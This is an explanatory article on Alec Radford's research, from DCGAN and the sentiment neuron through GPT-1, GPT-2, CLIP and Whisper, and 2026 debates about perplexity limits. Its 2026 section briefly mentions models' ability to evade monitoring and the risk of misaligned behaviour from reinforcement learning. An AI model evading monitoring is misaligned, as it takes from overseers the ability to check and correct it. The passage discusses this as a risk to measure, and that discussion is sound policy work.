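# Alec Radford's influence on AI scaling and public record on AI risk

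## Who is Alec Radford, and what did the sentiment neuron show?

Alec Radford is an American artificial intelligence researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2016 to 2024. Radford is listed first on the papers for GPT-1 and GPT-2, forerunners of the models behind ChatGPT, and on those for CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. Those papers helped persuade AI laboratories that a large network trained on plentiful data, with little hand-labelling, acquires abilities that nobody specifically trained it to have. Radford had earlier pursued the idea on a smaller scale, with photographs in 2015 and Amazon reviews in 2017. The network trained on reviews contained a single artificial neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable.

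### Career

Radford studied at Olin College of Engineering in Needham, Massachusetts, and left in August 2014 without a degree. By then Radford and three fellow students, Slater Victoroff, Diana Yuan and Madison May, had started a machine learning company, Indico, in their dormitory. *How a couple of Olin College students helped spark the AI chatbot* (Pressman, 2023) describes one of the first public demonstrations of generative AI, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in April 2016. Huang credited the work to the laboratory of Yann LeCun, a New York University researcher who also worked for Facebook, but Indico had developed the technology with Facebook's researchers.

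Radford joined OpenAI that year and left in December 2024 to pursue independent research, as TechCrunch's *Key ex-OpenAI researcher subpoenaed in AI copyright case* (2025) confirms. The case was against OpenAI, not Radford. Around March 2025 Radford became an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In 2026 Radford co-wrote a paper on data filtering, which keeps chosen material out of a model's training so that the model does not learn an unwanted capability.

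In *Introducing talkie*, also published that April, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented a language model trained only on English text from before 1931. They built it partly to learn how far a model can go beyond its training text, so they tested whether models trained on text that predates digital computers could learn to write Python from a few examples. So far, the models can produce only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. Anthropic and the funder Coefficient Giving supported the work with money and computing power.

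### How a language model learns

A language model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. It reads and predicts in units called tokens, usually words or parts of words. Suppose a review begins "The strap broke after two days and I am very". A model might give "disappointed" a probability of 0.3 and "pleased" a probability of 0.01, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. Training compares these guesses with what the reviewer actually wrote. If the next word was "disappointed", the model's loss on that token, the measure of how badly it predicted, is −log₂(0.3), or about 1.7 bits. If the word was "pleased", the loss is 6.6 bits. The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, again and again so as to lower the average loss over N tokens:

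L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the expression after Σ is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token, given all the tokens before it. Perplexity expresses the same measure as 2 to the power L. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the answers. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict parts of its data. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. Most language models today use the transformer, a network design published by Google researchers in 2017 that lets a model relate each token to the others in its context. Radford's experiment that year predated the transformer by a few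 months and used an older design, the recurrent network. A recurrent network reads a text one piece at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read in a fixed-length list of numbers, called its state.

Before 2018, most language systems learned from labelled examples. To sort film reviews, a team collected several thousand, had people mark each one as positive or negative, and trained a model for that job alone. Translation required starting again with pairs of translated sentences. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever explained the good reasons for this approach in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). Labels give training a clear objective. Without them, a system has to learn from a proxy task, such as reconstructing or predicting its input, which doesn't directly reward features that are useful for other jobs.

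Results up to then supported the habit. Skip-thought vectors, a 2015 method that learned to represent a sentence by predicting its neighbours in books, still performed worse than models trained with labels, even on tasks with only a few thousand labelled examples. But many systems did reuse word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words, learned by counting or predicting which words occur together. In 2015, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le also pre-trained whole networks on unlabelled text and then fine-tuned them, with strong results in text classification. A single model that could do many language tasks came later. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* presented GPT-2, which did rudimentary translation, summarisation and question answering with no training specific to those tasks.

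### Features without labels: DCGAN

Radford's first widely used result concerned images. A generative adversarial network, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator tries to tell the generator's images from real ones. Training was unstable and often ended in nonsense images. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) presented design rules that usually kept training stable, and named the resulting family of networks DCGAN. That stability was the work's biggest contribution, according to *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023).

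The paper's generated bedrooms and faces drew the attention, but its title is about representation, and the team tested whether the discriminator had learned reusable features. They trained a DCGAN on ImageNet photographs without labels, then fitted a simple linear classifier to the discriminator's internal features to sort the small pictures in CIFAR-10 into ten categories. The classifier reached 82.8% accuracy, above the best clustering-based method (82.0%) but below another method of learning without labels (84.3%). The gain was clearer where labels were scarce. With 1,000 labelled photographs of house numbers, the DCGAN features gave an error rate of 22.48%, a record for that number of labels. A network of the same design trained only on labelled photographs had an error rate of 28.87% on its validation set, so the design alone does not explain the result.

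Another test anticipated the work on reviews. Radford and colleagues marked 52 windows by hand in 150 generated images of bedrooms. They used the marks to find the internal features associated with windows, then switched those features off. The generator mostly stopped drawing windows and put doors or mirrors in their place.

### The sentiment neuron

At OpenAI, Radford turned to text. Radford and two colleagues at the time, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever, suspected that earlier attempts to learn sentence features without labels had used networks that were too small and the wrong training text. Training a model on romance and fantasy novels, for example, is unlikely to make it encode exactly how a customer feels about a product. So the three chose training text close to the task they meant to test, using more than 82 million Amazon product reviews from 1996 to 2014, or 38 billion bytes.

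The network was a multiplicative LSTM with a single recurrent layer of 4,096 units and about as many parameters as there were reviews. It was trained only to predict the next byte, which in English text is nearly always the next character. One pass through the data took about a month on four graphics processors and brought the loss to 1.12 bits per byte. Random guessing among the 256 possible byte values would give a loss of 8 bits.

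Radford and colleagues used labels only after this. They kept the network unchanged, ran labelled sentences through it and recorded its state at the end of each one, a list of 4,096 numbers. They then fitted a logistic regression to these lists. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the sentence is positive. They also penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values (an "L1 penalty"), which pushes the weights of unhelpful numbers towards zero.

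The accuracies below compare this classifier with the strongest competing figure that the paper gives for each test.

| Test | Material | Radford and colleagues | Strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, positive or negative | Sentences from film reviews | 91.8% | 90.2% |
| MR | Sentences from film reviews | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| CR | Sentences from product reviews | 91.4% | 86.3% |
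| IMDB | Whole film reviews | 92.88% | 94.09% |
| Yelp | Whole reviews of businesses | 95.22% | 95.64% |
| SUBJ | Subjective or objective sentences | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| MPQA | Polarity of opinions | 88.5% | 93.3% |

The Treebank result is the most informative. The previous record belonged to an ensemble of 30 models. The dataset has nearly 77,000 labels if phrases within sentences are counted, but the new classifier used only the 6,920 on whole sentences. With about a dozen labelled examples, it matched some earlier systems trained on the full set, and with a few hundred it beat them all. The product-review figure deserves less weight because its sentences come from Amazon and almost certainly overlap with the text the network was trained on.

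An L1 penalty helps most when nearly all features are irrelevant, and it noticeably improved the classifier when labels were few. When the team examined the classifier's weights to see which of the 4,096 features mattered, they found one unit that corresponded directly to sentiment. Its values on IMDB reviews formed two separate peaks, one for favourable reviews and one for unfavourable. Within a review, the value rose and fell as the writer moved between praise and complaint. A threshold on this one value classified 92.30% of IMDB reviews correctly. Using all 4,096 features raised accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points, so nearly everything the classifier could use about sentiment was in that one unit.

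To test whether the unit affected the network's output or only correlated with sentiment, the team had the network write reviews while they held the unit at +1 or −1. At +1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced lines such as "A waste of time and money." The control was imperfect. One review from the negative setting opens with "Great little item", and the team suggested that this may be because the training text had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The evidence is also limited to ten printed samples, with no measured success rate. Still, changing one number out of 4,096 visibly changed the tone of the text, so it is hard to dismiss the unit as a by-product.

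### Outside product reviews

The first limit appeared on the Yelp dataset, which has 598,000 labelled reviews of restaurants and other businesses, far more than any of the other datasets. Accuracy levelled off after about ten labels. Using ten thousand times as many added little more than one percentage point, and a linear classifier that used only short runs of words did slightly better. Radford and colleagues called this a "capacity ceiling" and offered several explanations. The model was trained on product reviews, which don't discuss hospitality or atmosphere. A network that works byte by byte tends to focus on the last few sentences of a long document. And a simple classifier on top of fixed features eventually stops improving, while a model trained end to end for the task can continue to improve.

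The network did worse on text that was less like product reviews. In one test, it rated how closely two sentences were related in meaning, using sentences drawn from descriptions of images and videos, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". Its scores had a correlation of 0.792 with human ratings, compared with 0.858 for skip-thought vectors, the method trained on books.

Even so, the central finding was real. The network was trained without sentiment labels, yet it came to represent sentiment in a form that people could find and manipulate. This probably happened because, as in the broken-strap example, keeping track of the reviewer's mood helps a model predict the next characters, so lowering the loss favours it. It is less clear why the concept ended up in one unit instead of being spread over hundreds. The paper leaves the question open, but suggests the way an LSTM updates each unit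 separately as one possible reason. Andrej Karpathy and colleagues had already found units in such networks that marked the position in a line or the inside of a quotation, and the paper describes the sentiment unit as largely the same phenomenon on a bigger scale.

The experiment supports few broader conclusions. Sentiment was about the most favourable concept to test, because product reviews are written to express it, and the team had chosen the training text to suit the test. The experiment does not show that prediction would produce equally tidy units for grammar, facts or reasoning. The team also still needed some labels to find the unit and set the cut-off. The month-long run produced only one network of one size, so it could not show how abilities grow with scaling, the practice of improving models mainly by increasing their size, data and computation.

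Radford and colleagues concluded from the experiment that the ordinary objective of predicting text was enough, "with no modifications", to learn high-quality representations. They took the plateau on Yelp as a sign that the model needed a better architecture and more capacity, and its failures on text other than reviews as a reason to train on a wider mix of text. GPT-1, a transformer pre-trained on books, followed in 2018.

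## How did GPT, CLIP and Whisper strengthen the case for scaling?

The sentiment neuron came from one network, one kind of text and one well-chosen task. Between 2018 and 2022, Radford and a changing group of OpenAI colleagues tried the same idea on books, web pages, captioned images and recorded speech. Each time they relied less on datasets hand-labelled for a single task and more on material that already existed.

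### GPT-1: books first, then tasks

*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, described the model now known as GPT-1 in 2018. It was a transformer with 12 layers and 117 million parameters, pre-trained on more than 7,000 unpublished books in genres such as adventure, fantasy and romance. The 2017 team had thought novels poorly suited to learning about customers' feelings, but books offer long stretches of continuous text, in which the next word may depend on something several paragraphs back. GPT-1 could use up to 512 tokens of context.

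The team then fine-tuned a copy of the model for each task. Earlier systems often added a purpose-built network for each task, but GPT-1 needed only one new output layer and a few separator tokens, because the team rewrote every task as a string of text. For a multiple-choice question, they joined the passage and question to each candidate answer in turn and had the model score each string.

During fine-tuning the model had two things to learn at once:

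L_total = L_task + 0.5 × L_text

L_task measures how badly the model predicts the labels, and L_text measures how badly it predicts the words in the labelled examples. L_text continues the model's training in the skill it learned in pre-training.

GPT-1 set records on 9 of 12 datasets. It raised accuracy from 77.6% to 86.5% on a test of choosing the right ending for a short story. But it scored 56.0%, below an earlier system's 61.7%, on a small dataset of 2,490 examples that tests whether one sentence follows from another. It also scored lower on film-review sentiment, reaching 91.3% when a successor to the 2017 review network, trained on text that closely matched the task, had already reached 93.2%.

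The most useful experiment removed one component at a time and compared average scores over eight tasks. Pre-training contributed the most. The full system averaged 74.7, while the same transformer without pre-training averaged 59.9, a loss of 14.8 points. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered the average to 69.1, but the LSTM had only one layer, so the comparison is loose. Dropping the extra term from the training objective raised the average slightly, to 75.0. That term seemed to help on larger datasets and hurt on smaller ones.

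Radford and colleagues also tested the pre-trained model on tasks before any fine-tuning. To classify a review, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability as the next word. Performance on such tests improved steadily during pre-training. The model was learning tasks it had not been explicitly trained to do, which became the subject of the next paper.

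### GPT-2: tasks hidden in web text

Predicting web pages can teach a model to translate because some pages contain translations, even though nobody wrote them as translation exercises. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper on GPT-2 by Radford, Wu and colleagues, gives examples from the model's training text. In one, a speaker who dislikes the word "perfume" adds, "It's somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'" A model that knows the French word will give "parfum" a higher probability at that point, and so have a lower loss, than one that doesn't. Another page gives a French phrase, then "translated to English:", then the translation.

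In the team's formal version of the argument, a system for one task learns p(output | input), but a general system has to learn p(output | input, task). Ordinary language can describe both the task and the input, so a labelled example can be written as text, and the supervised loss is the usual prediction loss counted only over the words of the answer. A perfect predictor of text would therefore also do the task perfectly. Whether a real model can come close has to be tested, and in the team's small preliminary experiments, learning this way was much slower than learning from explicit labels.

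They collected training text by following outbound links in Reddit posts with at least three "karma", a rough sign that other users found the link worthwhile. This produced about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They trained four models, which OpenAI released in stages during 2019, and tested them without fine-tuning. In this table, lower perplexity is better.

| Model | LAMBADA perplexity | Penn Treebank perplexity | One Billion Word perplexity |
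|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 99.8 | 46.5 | 21.8 |
| 117 million parameters | 35.1 | 65.9 | 75.2 |
| 345 million | 15.6 | 47.3 | 55.7 |
| 762 million | 10.9 | 40.3 | 44.6 |
| 1.5 billion (GPT-2) | 8.6 | 35.8 | 42.2 |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage that people can complete only if they have read at least 50 tokens of context. The fall in perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6 is like going from choosing among about 100 equally likely words to choosing among fewer than nine. When the team removed every test example that overlapped with the training text, perplexity rose only to 8.7, so memorised passages don't explain the improvement. The largest model set records on seven of eight language modelling datasets. The exception was One Billion Word, where the sentences are shuffled, which removes the long-range structure the model had learned to use.

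Results on practical tasks were much weaker. To get a summary, the team added "TL;DR:" after a news article. GPT-2 scored 21.4 on the standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, while three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0. Without the "TL;DR:" cue, its score fell to 15.0, so the model did respond to the instruction, though not very well. In French-to-English translation, it scored 11.5 on BLEU, which measures similarity to human translations, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. The team was surprised that GPT-2 did even that well, because they had filtered out non-English pages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

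GPT-2 answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, while the smallest model got no more than 1%. Radford tried 100 of the questions under the same conditions and got 14 right, or 17 by a more generous marking. Radford and colleagues called the zero-shot results far from usable, but the results clearly improved with model size. Even the largest model had not yet fitted its training text as well as it could, so a bigger one would probably do better, though they could not yet say by how much.

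### Scaling laws and GPT-3

Joel Hestness and colleagues had shown in 2017 that error falls predictably as models and datasets grow. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the pattern for transformers in detail. Radford was one of ten authors. They trained models with anything from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, and found that a simple formula, a scaling law, predicted the loss. With P for the number of parameters (leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions), and with enough data:

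L(P) = (P₀ / P)^0.076

P₀ is a constant fitted to the experiments. Dividing L(10P) by L(P) shows the effect of making a model ten times larger. The constant cancels and leaves 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, so ten times the parameters cuts the loss by about 16%. A model with a loss of 4 bits per token would drop to 3.36 bits, and its perplexity would fall from 16 to about 10. Another factor of ten would bring the loss to 2.82 bits. Halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

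Those are steep costs for modest gains, but the formula still became an argument for spending the money. Similar laws held for data and computation, some across more than seven orders of magnitude, while details such as the network's depth or width mattered little. A laboratory could use small experiments to estimate the loss of a model it had not built. But the law does not predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss, a limitation that matters again in the debates of 2026.

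*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Brown, Mann and 29 colleagues including Radford, described GPT-3. The model was a test of scaling because it had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and a very similar design. Users could put a few worked examples in the prompt and the model would continue the pattern, with no change to its parameters. On the set of factual questions where GPT-2 had scored 4.1%, GPT-3 scored 29.9% with examples in the prompt. Performance on some other tasks barely improved, and GPT-3 did no better than chance when asked whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

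The 2020 paper on scaling laws put too much weight on model size and too little on data. It recommended that developers with ten times the computing power make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that the two should grow equally, by a bit over three times each. The earlier team had used the same learning-rate schedule regardless of the length of training, which made extra data look less valuable than it is. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed the company's 280-billion-parameter Gopher using the same amount of computing. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. The case for scaling survived, but the largest models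 of 2020 and 2021 were too big for the amount of text used to train them, and the supply of good text became a more pressing constraint.

### Captions and transcripts in place of labels

All of this work used text, where the next word serves as the label, so people don't have to add labels. The standard image dataset, ImageNet, depended on people sorting photographs into fixed categories, and a classifier trained on it could recognize only those categories.

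Radford, Kim and colleagues used text that people had already written as labels. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the CLIP paper, they gathered 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. In training, the model receives 32,768 images and their captions at a time. It learns to make each image's numbers similar to those of its own caption and different from those of the other 32,767 captions. The team had first tried predicting captions word by word, but this used computation far less efficiently.

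To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each possible category, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the closest match. Users can add a category by writing another caption. CLIP classified 76.2% of ImageNet test photographs correctly without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training examples. This matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a well-known network trained on all of those examples. An earlier model that also used none of them had reached 11.5%.

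The more persuasive comparison, to my reader's eye or anyone's, is with unfamiliar pictures.

CLIP and a ResNet-101 were equally accurate on ImageNet, but on a set of sketches CLIP recognised 60.2% of the objects and the ResNet only 25.2%. The ResNet did worse because it had learned the look of ImageNet photographs as well as the look of the objects themselves.

CLIP also did poorly on handwritten digits, among the easiest tests in machine learning. It was right 88% of the time, worse than a simple logistic regression on the raw pixels. The team found almost nothing resembling those digits in the training images. They concluded that CLIP does little to fix the brittleness of neural networks and mostly avoids it by training on so much data that few inputs are new. Their conclusion is a reasonable caution about scaling in general.

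Whisper applied the approach to speech. Carefully checked collections of recordings and transcripts were small. One prominent system combined seven of them and had 5,140 hours. Other systems had learned from up to a million hours of audio without transcripts, but still needed fine-tuning before they could transcribe anything. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), Radford, Kim and colleagues used 680,000 hours of web audio that already had transcripts, including 117,000 hours in languages other than English. Some of the transcripts were poor, and the team wrote filters to discard those that looked like the output of other speech recognition software. This is called weakly supervised learning because Whisper, unlike GPT-2, had paired answers to learn from, but nobody had made or checked them for training.

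"Zero-shot" therefore means here that Whisper had no training examples from the datasets used to test it, though it had seen a great deal of other transcription. On LibriSpeech, a standard set of audiobook recordings, it got 2.7% of words wrong, the same as a comparison model trained on LibriSpeech itself. Across 13 other English test sets, including phone calls and meetings, the comparison model averaged 29.3% of words wrong and Whisper 12.8%. As with CLIP, the advantage appeared when the test data differed from the specialized model's training data. Whisper's stated limits include sometimes getting stuck repeating a phrase on long recordings, or producing a transcript with no relation to the audio.

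### Pre-training in 2026

Developers now use reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the top score on its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering.

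OpenAI's chief scientist still considers prediction central to AI. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued on 22 November that most other methods harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He also published OpenAI's measurements of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out material from the company's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

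Raschka (2026) took the figures as confirmation of the title *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. They also contain a long flat stretch. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar scores, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from later stages of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted the suggestion that the recent drop is an artefact of measurement, but noted that OpenAI had little held-out data and that it is hard to compare models that divide text into tokens differently.

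Pachocki proposed that laboratories set common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

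Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, it leaves out reinforcement learning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, laboratories could adjust their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pre-training alone would push them towards more reinforcement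 learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models and found that, among those with equal perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If the same holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be a large effect, but developers under a cap would have a strong incentive to put more effort into improvements that don't lower perplexity.

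Radford's recent work on pre-training concerns the data. The argument for GPT-2 relied on the variety of the web, and nearly every language model since has learned from the web, directly or through the output of other models. So it is hard to know which of their abilities come from language in general and which come from the web. Talkie, the model trained on English text from before 1931, offers a way to find out. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as Chinchilla. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computation.

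Talkie did worse than its twin on average, especially on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 closed about half the gap. The two were similar on basic language understanding and arithmetic, so those abilities don't seem to need the web. The rest of the gap is harder to interpret because the old text, which software has to read from scanned pages, also contains more errors. In the team's experiments, a model trained on such output learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning raised that to about 70%. Some later text also got through the filters, and talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, which they think is enough for a model about as capable as the original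 ChatGPT.

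## How much credit do colleagues and commentators give Radford?

On the podcast Invest Like the Best in the summer of 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named Radford as the unsung figure in the company's history. The segment on Radford lasted 52 seconds in an episode of nearly an hour, so it is limited evidence of his influence. Other colleagues from the GPT years have been more specific. Most of them say Radford's experiments convinced the people around him, which is a narrower claim than saying he came up with scaling.

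### What colleagues remember

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, singled out Radford as responsible for many of the advances in the sentiment neuron work, which he called the precursor to GPT-1 (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He was speaking in a public conversation with Jensen Huang in March 2023, recorded the day after GPT-4 launched, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023).

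In Sutskever's account, Radford supplied evidence for a hunch that others already had. Sutskever says he believed from OpenAI's earliest days that a system could learn without labels by compressing data. A good predictor makes it possible to store a text in fewer bits, and the loss gives the number of bits. At 1.12 bits per byte, the review network could in principle shrink its reviews to about a seventh of their size, not counting the space for the network itself. Sutskever reasoned that a network can compress text that well only by picking up the regularities in it, including whether the customer is happy. He also says that many people at OpenAI believed in scale from the start and that the open question was what to use it for.

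Greg Brockman, another founder, told a TED audience in 2023 that the sentiment result was the first time anyone had seen meaning emerge from a purely syntactic process. He said OpenAI then knew it had to scale the method up. Word vectors had already captured a good deal of meaning, so "first" overstates the result's novelty.

Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and now runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has given the fullest account. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he came to believe in scaling gradually between 2014 and 2017. This began at the Chinese company Baidu, where he was building a speech recogniser and kept seeing the same patterns as he added layers, data and training time. He already thought, in the abstract, that predicting the next word would force a model to learn much else. Radford's work on GPT-1 convinced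 him, because a model that could predict text needed only a little fine-tuning to do other tasks, which he called "halfway to everywhere".

Amodei gave Radford more qualified credit in early 2026, in a second interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei*. He said GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of text and its gains did not carry over well to other kinds. The models began to generalise, he said, when "we" trained GPT-2 on pages linked from Reddit. He also recalled his own document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in which he argued that clever methods matter little compared with computing power, plenty of varied data, long training, numerical stability and an objective that still works at very large scale.

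He dates that document to 2017 but says he wrote it just after GPT-1 came out, which was in June 2018. Later in the interview he says he first saw the scaling in 2019 and gave it even odds. Recollections this imprecise are poor evidence of who thought of something first, since the rival claims are often only months apart.

David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI, remembers Radford's indifference to looking original. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a podcast from 2024, he described rushing to help Radford finish the GPT-2 paper. The section on the model ran to about a paragraph, because the model was a standard transformer with small changes. The two of them looked at it and expected the field's veterans to hate the paper for its lack of novelty. Luan thinks it was one of the early papers to care only about solving the problem. (A remark in the same episode that Radford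 was "very obsessed with Transformers" comes from the host, not from Luan.)

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, credits the papers more than Radford himself. In Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he predicted that people looking back from 2035 would name only three fundamental ideas: language models built on transformers, the scaling of their pre-training, and reasoning. He summed up the first two as "GPT-1 and GPT-2, basically", and Radford is the first author on both papers. McGrew also remembers Radford, Amodei and Sutskever looking at the newly trained GPT-3 in 2020, when the next steps already seemed fairly obvious.

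Journalists tend to give a simpler account. Erin Neil, writing in The New Yorker in June 2025, described GPT-1 as a kind of magic trick in which "something came from nothing", and said Radford's experiments laid the groundwork for ChatGPT. They did, but the GPT-1 paper has three other authors and is mainly about fine-tuning a model to classify text and answer questions, with very little about getting it to write.

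All the colleagues have a stake in how this history is told. Altman, Sutskever and Brockman co-founded OpenAI. Luan tells the story partly as a lesson in management, since his job was to move people and computing power towards whatever was working. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that he and the others who left to start Anthropic were "among the first believers" in giving models ever more computing power, which is also a good founding story for an AI company. Their praise for Radford is easier to believe because it credits someone else. Amodei, for example, had no obvious reason to say that a colleague who stayed at OpenAI had convinced him.

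### Earlier and parallel work

Radford did not invent GPT-1's method of pre-training followed by fine-tuning. Dai and Le, at Google, had used it in 2015, and one of their two versions pre-trained the model to predict the next word. In January 2018 Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published ULMFiT. They pre-trained a recurrent network on Wikipedia articles, continued the training on text from the target task, and then trained it to classify. With 100 labelled examples, ULMFiT could match a model trained from scratch on 100 times as many.

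Matthew Peters and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington followed with ELMo in February. They fed the internal states of a pre-trained network into purpose-built systems for six tasks. GPT-1 came out four months later.

Radford and colleagues acknowledged that the closest work to their own was by Dai and Le and by Howard and Ruder, but their system used a transformer and went well beyond text classification. Google had developed both the transformer and the particular version they used, which came from a January 2018 paper on generating Wikipedia articles. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, co-wrote that paper.

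Judging by 2018 alone, Radford's team had a good result with GPT-1 in a crowded field, and Google soon beat it with BERT, in October. Jacob Devlin and colleagues trained BERT to fill in words hidden from a passage, using the context on both sides. A version built to match GPT-1's size averaged 79.6 on a standard set of language tasks, against 75.1 for GPT-1, though BERT had learned from about four times as much text.

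Radford's stronger claim to originality is GPT-2. BERT was good at understanding a passage but poorly suited to continuing one, so developers had to fine-tune it for each task. GPT-2 kept predicting from left to right, so a user could describe a task in words and have the model continue the text. This too had a partial precedent in 2018, when Bryan McCann and colleagues at Salesforce put ten tasks into question-and-answer form for a single model, but they trained it on labelled examples of all ten. Radford and colleagues showed that a model could begin to do such tasks without labelled examples.

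*The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 2*, a history of these papers, describes GPT-2 as the same recipe with more of everything, and the discovery of zero-shot ability as gradual and somewhat accidental. "Accidental" fairly describes how the discovery began, because the GPT-1 team ran zero-shot tests only to understand why pre-training helped. But they could have published GPT-1 without those tests, and they chose to build their next project around the results.

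### Who made the models large

The author lists show more people sharing the work over time. Radford and Jeffrey Wu are marked as equal contributors to GPT-2, as are the two senior authors, Amodei and Sutskever, in a separate pair. GPT-3 has 31 authors, with Tom Brown first, and its paper sets out who did what. Amodei designed and led the research. Brown and several others built the systems to train such a large model. Kaplan and Sam McCandlish predicted that a giant model would continue to improve, and used scaling laws to help choose its size. Radford worked with Ben Mann to collect and clean the training data.

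The GPT-3 team also credited Radford with first showing that language models can learn from a few examples in the prompt, the ability GPT-3 became famous for. The division of labour was similar in the 2020 scaling laws paper, where Kaplan and McCandlish led the research and Radford helped with the datasets and the transformer code.

Money and computing power mattered more with every model. OpenAI trained GPT-1 in a month on eight graphics processors, using just under one petaflop/s-day, the work a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, nearly 4,000 times as much. A small team with a good idea could manage GPT-1, but GPT-3 required people to raise a great deal of money and refuse computing time to other projects.

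Luan believes this is where OpenAI beat Google. He told Latent Space that "the real story of GPT starts at Google", which had the inventors of the transformer and far more computing power. Shazeer was already talking there about models with a trillion parameters, and while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, Luan worried every day that Shazeer would get there first. When Luan later worked at Google, he saw that the way its Brain laboratory shared processors had prevented this. Researchers bought processor time with credits, so anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. Luan thinks Google would have "destroyed us" if it had given Shazeer half its chips.

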